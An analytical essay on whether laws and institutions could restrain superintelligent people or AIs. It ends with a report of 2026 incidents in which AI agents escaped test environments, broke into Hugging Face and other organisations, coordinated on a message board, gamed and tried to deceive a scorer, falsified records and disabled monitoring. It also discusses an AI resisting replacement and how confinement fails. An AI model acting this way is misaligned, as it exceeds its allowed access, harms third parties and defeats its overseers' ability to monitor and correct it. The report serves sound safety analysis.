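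A related danger on Benson-Tilsen's list is that people may end up increasing only IQ, because they can measure it more easily than wisdom. He compares the result to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but a three-year-old's self-control. He warns that he doesn't believe everything on the list. His general reply, in an earlier essay, is that greater intelligence should also help with judgement and values, because judgement is a difficult mental task and even good values depend on understanding. I think this is partly right, because someone who understands other people better will make fewer mistakes about what hurts them. But better understanding does nothing to restrain someone who knows they are hurting others and doesn't mind.

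### A person who runs on a computer

The owners of an emulation could base it on someone they had known for decades. But the emulation would lack most of an enhanced human's other advantages, because its owners could copy, speed up and edit it, and it might edit itself.

Copying a person makes their flaws matter much more. If a government enhanced a thousand different people and one proved murderous, the other 999 could oppose them, but a thousand copies of a murderous person would all start with the same intentions. Elections and markets usually involve people with different aims, so copies of one person could legally dominate both if the copies made up a large part of the population.

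Speed removes another safeguard, because other people would have little time to notice a change in character. Suppose, for illustration, that a decent and stable person has a one in a thousand chance each year of becoming dangerous. Over fifty years, the chance is about 5 per cent. An emulation running a thousand times faster would live through 3,000 subjective years in three calendar years, and its chance would be about 95 per cent. The true yearly risk might be much lower, but nobody could check, since no person has lived for 3,000 years.

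Vinge raised a related difficulty when he wrote about immortality. He thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity for a few thousand years would look like a repeating tape loop. To avoid this it would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the person it had once been. If it might lose sympathy for its own earlier self, other people have less reason to rely on its sympathy for them. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. After enough of this, it would be hard to identify the person whose good character the owners had originally vouched for.

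Emulation has one advantage over biological enhancement, because researchers could save a copy before each change, test the altered version under many conditions and restore the earlier one if something went wrong. But the tests would have to take place in confinement, and an emulation that suspected it was being tested could behave well until the test ended. Keeping conscious copies of a person to test and delete them would also be seriously wrong in itself.

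This decision may be a very long way off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and a working copy would require more than a wiring diagram. If Yudkowsky's comparison with the bird is right, someone will build a superintelligent AI before anyone can upgrade a scanned brain.

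### Do abler people behave better?

Some evidence suggests that more intelligent people cooperate more. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning and sorted them by score into higher and lower groups, without telling them. Members of each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. In each round, both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat, but each earns most by cheating a partner who cooperates. After every round, each pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another, so a pair could expect to play about four rounds.

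Both kinds of group cooperated about equally at first. As the players gained experience, cooperation rose almost to its maximum in the high-scoring groups and declined in the others. Agreeable and conscientious players also cooperated more, but only temporarily.

In another version of the experiment, a pair was less likely to meet again, so a player had less to lose by cheating. The difference between the groups disappeared. The high-scoring players were apparently better at seeing that cheating would lose them later cooperation, and they cooperated when this mattered. The experiment therefore doesn't show that intelligence makes people kinder, and it is reassuring only about a person who needs other people.

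Power can also change how people behave, whatever their intelligence. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues tested this with real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Some participants became leaders who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose a division that benefited the group, or pay themselves more while reducing the total. The researchers varied the number of followers and the range of choices leaders had. In a first study of 478 people, leaders with more followers or more choices abused their position more.

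In a second study of 240 people, the researchers measured participants' honesty beforehand and tracked their behavior over time. The more honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. This is a problem for any plan to enhance only people of proven character, because a candidate's record shows only how she behaved with the power she had, and good behavior in the first rounds of this game did not guarantee good behavior in the later ones.

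The experiment was limited to a laboratory and small sums of money, while most real leaders face stronger temptations and stronger penalties. Its leaders were also ordinary people who had just received a little power, and someone who had spent years preparing for power might do better.

We can't infer from either experiment how a mind far outside the human range would behave. The participants varied over the normal range of intelligence, and a trend within that range may stop or reverse beyond it. The leaders had power only because the researchers gave it to them, and they lost it when the game ended. In the repeated game, even the cleverest player had a partner of similar ability who could respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate in the next round. A superintelligent human among ordinary people might never meet such a partner.

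## Could laws and institutions made by ordinary people restrain a much abler agent?

People seldom rely on their equals to punish cheating, which matters because a superintelligent human might never meet an equal. A burglar may be stronger and cleverer than every local police officer and still go to prison, because the officers outnumber him, share records and keep looking for him while he sleeps. If such arrangements also worked on a superintelligence, nobody would need to build a guardian to protect everyone else from it.

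### Confinement

Some people hope to avoid the problem by never letting the agent out. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expected superhuman minds to arrive and agreed that they would threaten the existing human order. According to Vinge, Drexler proposed confining them with rules or physical limits so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

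Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. They wouldn't need to break anything, because the masters want advice and so have to let some of it through, and then they act on it.

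"Intrinsically" is too strong, though. Extra thinking time helps a prisoner find a way out only if one exists. A mind that may only submit mathematical proofs, which a simple program checks line by line, has far fewer means of escape than one that advises a finance ministry. Keepers can therefore make confinement safer by accepting only answers they can check completely. But that rules out many of the questions they would want a superintelligence to answer, such as how to end a war, because they could test those answers only by acting on them.

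Vinge saw a similar drawback in building rules into the mind itself. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than versions without them, so people competing with one another would develop the more dangerous versions. He regretted this, because he liked the idea of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities that could grant every safe wish. He expected legal bans to fail for the same reason. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he argued, that a law against it ensures that someone else gets it first.

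Several AI agents got past their developers' limits in 2026. Even if confinement worked, it couldn't make release safe, because a confined agent hasn't been released.

### Justice between unequals

According to an old argument in political philosophy, justice depends on rough equality of power, which suggests that law would not restrain a released superintelligence either. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. Without a government, everyone is therefore in danger and has a reason to accept a common authority.

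In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined the opposite case, in which rational creatures live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own no property. The relationship would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

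H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, gave a more cautious version in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He counted approximate equality among the plain facts about people that explain why they need law and why it works. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart noted that states are much less equal than people, and that this is partly why international law has a different character.

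The argument applies less to a superintelligent human than to a superintelligent AI. The human would still have to sleep, and a large enough crowd could overpower her. Copies of an AI could work in shifts on computers in several countries, and shutting down one copy would leave the rest running.

A legal system can give rights to people with no power, as it does to newborn babies, who can't resist anybody. But adults make and enforce those rights, and a baby is safe only as long as enough adults care about babies. Hume would say that adults protect babies out of humanity rather than justice. If a superintelligence respected human rights for the same reason, its motives would keep people safe, and the law would add little.

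### When the abler group makes the law

An enhanced group that could rewrite the law would not have to break it. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes, partly because they thought human rights rest on membership of one species. They feared that genetic alteration would eventually produce a new species or subspecies, which would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". They added that ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the altered humans first.

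The draft treaty would require countries to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose inheritable genes someone had deliberately altered. It would therefore restrain the genetic engineer before the abler person exists. Countries have never adopted the treaty, although some have laws of their own. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but by then the girls were over a year old.

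Annas and colleagues call the potential for genocide "predictable", which is too confident. They give little evidence that a separate species would emerge, and people have committed genocide against their own species, so a shared humanity has never been much of a safeguard. Their remark about a pre-emptive strike is more useful, because it describes a war that could start without either side being wicked, simply because each feared that the other was about to attack.

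The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a less violent possibility in a chapter of the 2009 book *Human Enhancement*, and the economist Hanson (2009) quotes the central passage in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city, because a cleverer majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Others then take away some of their rights for their protection. If most people were enhanced, they would arrange society to suit themselves, and today's normal adults might become incompetent in the same way. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would then be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humanitarian intent, and answers yes.

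Hanson asks paternalists who think a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives whether they would accept the same treatment from future people with greatly enhanced minds.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a similar worry about politics. Democracies already have institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand, and they don't let children vote. Beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might claim the same right to set up institutions that ordinary adults can't understand. Ordinary people would then lose their say over their own future without anyone breaking a law, and if the loss were permanent, it would count as grave harm.

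Some philosophers answer that ability matters only up to a threshold. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a classical liberal version, in which competent people may restrict incompetent people's liberties for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to normal adults. Wikler's farm poses a problem for this view, because if competence depends on one's surroundings, the enhanced could push normal adults below the threshold just by making everyday life more complicated.

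Allen Buchanan's threshold, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), is less exposed to that problem because it concerns moral status. He holds that every person has full moral status and that nobody can rise above it, however much cleverer or stronger they become. By this standard, a superintelligence would have no more right to life than a farm labourer. Agar (2012) disagrees, arguing that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible and that creating them would be bad.

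Buchanan's view has the more attractive consequences for ordinary people, but it would not protect them even if it were correct. Slaves had the same moral status as their owners and were enslaved anyway. A superintelligence that accepted Buchanan's argument might treat people well, but the argument would not help restrain one that didn't care about morality.

### Would it pay to keep the law?

Hanson offers a reason for abler agents to respect the law that doesn't depend on their being good. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among robots vastly more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects humans to live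 comfortably on their "retirement income", though not at the centre of events.

Laws would restrain robots best if robots couldn't rob people without weakening the rules that protect their own property. But governments have often robbed one group while still protecting the property of others. The Nazi government, for example, took the property of Germany's Jews while other Germans kept theirs. A single superintelligence would also have no other robots it needed to keep the peace with.

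Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain in more detail how law might make peace worthwhile. Under present law an AI has no rights or duties, because it is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is replaced. That gives the company, and perhaps the government, a reason to act before the AI can.

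They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both leave the other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own purposes. Suppose such trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 10. Peace is now the best response to peace, but attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side's best choice depends on *q*, the chance that the other side stays peaceful. Staying peaceful has an expected value of 10*q* and attacking has an expected value of 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so peace is the better choice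 when *q* is above one in seven.

A promise not to switch AIs off would do less, in their view. It helps the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to break it once keeping it became inconvenient. Each trade makes both sides better off, and a long series of small bargains lets each side learn whether the other keeps its word.

An AI could still gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose it earns £1,000 an hour from research and can do in one minute a maintenance job that takes a person an hour. It could earn about £17 from research in that minute, so it gains by paying someone £10 to do the job. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. The argument fails if the AI needs the same resources that keep people alive. If the energy that supports the worker for that hour could earn the AI another £20, the AI would do better without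 her. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this possibility but think a powerful AI might remove the shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors.

Peace could also come on very poor terms for people. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and people could bargain for at most about 2 per cent. That might be plenty for Hanson's retirees if the economy had grown enormously, but they would have no way to defend it.

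The scheme is meant for AIs of moderate power, which people can't simply control but which would still suffer in a war. If an AI could attack while losing almost nothing, giving it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Salib and Goldstein think that few AIs would be so powerful. Such an AI would need weapons that killed people before they could respond in any way, including by destroying the resources it wanted. But a superintelligence is the kind of agent most likely to have such weapons, so the scheme is least dependable in the case that matters most to this report.

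Rights might even help an AI become that powerful. It could spend its lawful earnings on computers and research until it no longer needed people, who would then lose a conflict they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of themselves. People could also build a system to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since losing that production would probably hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

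### What a penalty has to do

All these duties depend on someone noticing when an AI breaks them. An agent that weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule if

p × F > G

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes the agent, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, which the agent keeps even if it is punished. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 1,000, the penalty deters the agent only if the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent. An agent clever enough to cut the chance to 2 per cent faces an expected penalty of only 20, so it will break the rule. Legislators would have to raise the penalty above 5,000 to deter it, but a court can't take more from an agent than the agent has.

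Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs rights partly to increase *F*. Suppose an AI values its continued operation at 1,000 but already expects a 90 per cent chance that its owner will replace it. The threat of shutdown then takes away only 100 in expectation, so even certain detection would only cancel the gain from breaking the law. An AI with property and a secure future would have more reason to obey. A superintelligent human already has property, freedom and perhaps a family, so the law can threaten her with losses that it can't impose on an AI without rights.

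However, rights would not make an AI easier to catch. Even human offenders can keep their chance of being caught low for years. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission about Bernard Madoff's investment business in 2000. The commission's staff examined Madoff more than once, but they failed to understand the good evidence they had received and missed an enormous fraud. It collapsed only in 2008, when Madoff's clients asked for more money than he had. A superintelligence could produce accounts that no human investigator would understand.

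Less able people sometimes catch abler ones. An accountant can recognise a fraud she could never have designed, and investigators may need only one mistake to catch an offender. These advantages help most against repeated offences that leave records. An agent that plans a single decisive act gives investigators far fewer chances.

Deterrence also depends on the courts surviving the attempt. An agent that tried to take control of a country would be punished only if it failed, because success would put it beyond the courts' power. Suppose the agent values success at 100,000 and failure, including the punishment, at minus 1,000. The attempt is then worthwhile even with a 1 per cent chance of success. With a larger prize, an even smaller chance would be enough, unless the agent's values limit how much the prize could matter to it. For an agent without such limits, the threat of punishment cannot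 replace someone able to stop the attempt while it is under way.

### Companies and governments

People already restrain some agents that are abler than any individual. A large company employs thousands of specialists and can outlive all of them, and a state has an army as well. Salib and Goldstein treat corporations as a precedent because they are intelligent agents whose goals often differ from everyone else's. Courts enforce companies' contracts and fine companies that break the law, and most governments leave office when voters reject them.

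But companies and governments consist of people. A company's own bookkeeper can report it to the police, and a government that orders a massacre needs soldiers who are willing to shoot. A regulator can also hire lawyers as good as a company's. A company is abler than any individual but not abler than the rest of society, so Hobbes's rough equality still holds at a larger scale.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their labour or consent. If AI replaced them, companies and governments would have less reason to satisfy them, even if every election and law remained in place. Losing influence in one area could also speed up its loss in others. For instance, a company that no longer needed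 workers could spend its profits on persuading the government to rely less on people too.

This could happen without any AI breaking a law or planning a takeover, so the argument is a serious problem for Hanson's retirees. They would depend on courts to protect their property when they no longer contributed anything that the courts, or whoever ran them, needed.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since a government with a large income from oil needs less from its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its oil and still is, so good institutions may survive for decades after a government stops depending on its citizens'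 taxes. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as officials, soldiers and judges, while the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about a government that doesn't need its citizens for these jobs.

### Whom the laws of 2026 bind

The main AI safety laws of 2026 place duties on the people who build or sell AI, because an AI can't be a party to a case. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for these companies lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act also place duties on developers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

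On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

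Regulating developers makes sense because they have offices, bank accounts and employees who might report them, so a court can find them and take something they value. They also control the agent until they release it. But the penalties may be too small. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which a company with a yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about every half an hour. The EU can fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion, which is enough to concern its directors.

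In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) would go much further. He thinks people can't control a system they can neither understand nor predict, so he wants governments to prevent anyone from building one. He proposes hard limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careless. Vinge would reply that someone else would then build the system first. Aguirre answers that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check who has them and build limits into the hardware. This seems a good answer as long as chips remain so hard to make and AI needs so many of them.

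Limits like these might prevent a dangerous release, but they would not make one safe. Once an agent is free, a law that binds its developer gives the developer a strong reason to stop the agent but no new means of doing so. The AI laws don't cover a superintelligent human. Ordinary criminal law would bind her directly, but it relies on investigators she could probably outwit.

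## What happened in 2026 when AI agents went beyond their limits?

During 2026, AI agents broke into company and government computers, although nobody had told them to. None of these agents was a superintelligence, so the incidents are an easy test of whether ordinary people and institutions can stop an agent that goes beyond its limits. Failing this test would be a bad sign, though passing it would prove little about a superintelligence. Most of the agents were supposed to be confined, so outsiders had to deal with agents that nobody had meant to release.

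### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

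OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the isolation had been failing since May. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue.

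Heavy use by the agents put the shared service out of action, and on 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator powers over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

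Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had worked out that autonomous agents were responsible for the intrusion, but it didn't know whose they were, and it reported the intrusion to the police. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alarm, on 19 July, was about something else agents had done, this time to OpenAI's own systems. While dealing with that, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on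 21 July.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

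Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got each answer, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

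Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for answers. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test. They were also trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never included in its version.

This is some evidence that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals. Nobody had given the agents a goal that mentioned Hugging Face, yet they sought access, information and allies because these seemed useful for passing a test. They also divided up the work. While it was active, one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

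However, not all of the agents tried to stay in operation, which Bostrom lists as a common instrumental goal. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the others would learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little working time left. An agent that does not care about its own survival can still be dangerous if it helps a group.

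The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help one another. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Bengio's warning that a system may understand what people want without doing it describes the agents that joined in fairly well.

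Training probably made this worse. OpenAI found that the research model sometimes earned rewards by cheating during training, and cheated more often as training went on. The scoring programs could not always distinguish cheating from a good answer, so OpenAI's engineers sometimes rewarded cheating without intending to.

### Medicare and the other cases

On 18 June, more than three weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to the Australian government's Medicare portal, a national site for health data. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, and a hearing followed on 6 October. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the unauthorised access himself. If OpenAI had discovered the access in June, it would have had another reason to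 stop its tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that three other developers, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had incidents during tests, and that each blamed a misconfigured test environment left connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In Meta's case, an outside testing firm made the mistake, and the model altered another company's internal systems.

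OpenAI kept finding more cases of its own. On 16 September it announced six more, along with a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Prokerala (2026), in *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, reports that about 50 petabytes of data were under review and that OpenAI still regarded the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it had found.

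In mid-October OpenAI described four more incidents from June. In one, a model that was supposed to look up public information took 147,451 rows from an organisation's private tables and did not tell its evaluators. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. By then OpenAI's public list included 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

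Some of the incidents were less serious than they sound. Financiarul describes an agent that made an unauthorised payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, but *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обошли защиту сайтов и вывели криптовалюту с чужого кошелька* (2026) explains that the wallet held worthless test tokens. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits, but these were tests that readers never saw. The agents also sent the foundation's sites millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

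Outsiders revealed at least one case. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent left a message on a backup page advising the others how to continue.

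### How long did people take?

The table shows delays, counted from the first day of each event, for the cases with the clearest dates. A delay is given as a range when only the month of the event or its discovery is known.

| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Response | Days to detection | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, from the victim's side | 11–13 July | 13 July | 16 July | Cut off the agents and told the police | 2 | 5 |
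| The same attack, from OpenAI's side | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Stopped all use of the research model by 25 July | 9 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | Hearing on 6 October | 44–74 | 84 |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | By 16 October | Tighter security controls | 67–96 | Up to 112 |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Halted outside cyber tests | Up to 120 | 91–120 |
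| OpenAI's September escape | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Paused training until 1 October | 0 | Up to 5 |

Hugging Face noticed the attack after two days, a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. That was still slow, since the agents had gained an administrator's powers within 13 hours. The attack began on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

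The true delays are probably longer than those in the table, because it can include only incidents that somebody has found. An intrusion in June that nobody discovers until next year would have a longer delay than any listed here.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI thought it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes this as a pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models that OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

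Anthropic at first saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company believed its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Axios also noted that both companies had slowed some of their work, but "neither is stopping".

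On 20 September another OpenAI research model got limited internet access because staff had misconfigured its environment. OpenAI stopped that run and paused training of its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded, and found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no way for agents to "trivially" reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with some effort.

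Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a report by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This may be the most encouraging response of the year, because the company acted before the model reached the public and presumably lost money by doing so. But OpenAI caught the problem only because the model misbehaved during testing, and a model that behaved well until its release would have passed.

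Governments did less than the companies. Australia held its hearing, and the American government relied mainly on the voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction under the same law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, may have made a prosecution less likely by saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

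### Did people stop the agents?

Someone who trusts existing institutions could find much of this reassuring. Nobody died, and the only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that appear to be connected with the tests. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, and the developers admitted what had happened, notified other victims and accepted costly delays. OpenAI also reports that the instructions and controls it uses for its public products can reduce a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100.

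But the damage at Hugging Face was small largely because the agents used their access to look for clues about a test. They had an administrator's powers over part of its systems, and agents with the same powers and worse aims could have done much more harm in the same two days.

It is also unclear how much people did to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including every central organiser they had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but they don't know why. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

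Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to badly configured tests, which isn't very reassuring either. The mistake explains how a model could reach another company's computers, but not why it broke into them. A released agent will have internet access on purpose, so its behaviour there matters more than how it got there. The hundredfold reduction is more relevant to a released agent, but OpenAI measured it itself, after the attack and on the kind of test that had just gone wrong.

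### What an abler agent would change

OpenAI missed or misjudged signs of trouble in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, even though the agents were making little effort to hide from people. They wrote tens of thousands of messages to one another and often described their plans openly in their reasoning. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent trying to avoid human attention could have left far fewer signs.

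Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All were obvious, small-scale tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its own graders and monitors rely on. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the outside researchers lacked the time and authority to settle the matter. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from their report. That scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

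On 28 July, just before its researchers began this work, METR called for independent investigations that also trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. That might be fast enough to prevent a repeat, but not to stop an attack that lasts a weekend.

OpenAI had not been looking very carefully for this kind of behaviour, so the long delays don't prove that the agents were hard to catch. Once it looked carefully, it caught the September escape on the day it happened. People can learn from a disaster they survive, and an institution that handled one badly may do well within months.

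They also have to learn faster than the agents improve. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked this. In early October, after training had resumed, agents working on ordinary programming tasks disabled or removed some of OpenAI's monitoring. tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* quotes the company as saying it has no convincing explanation.

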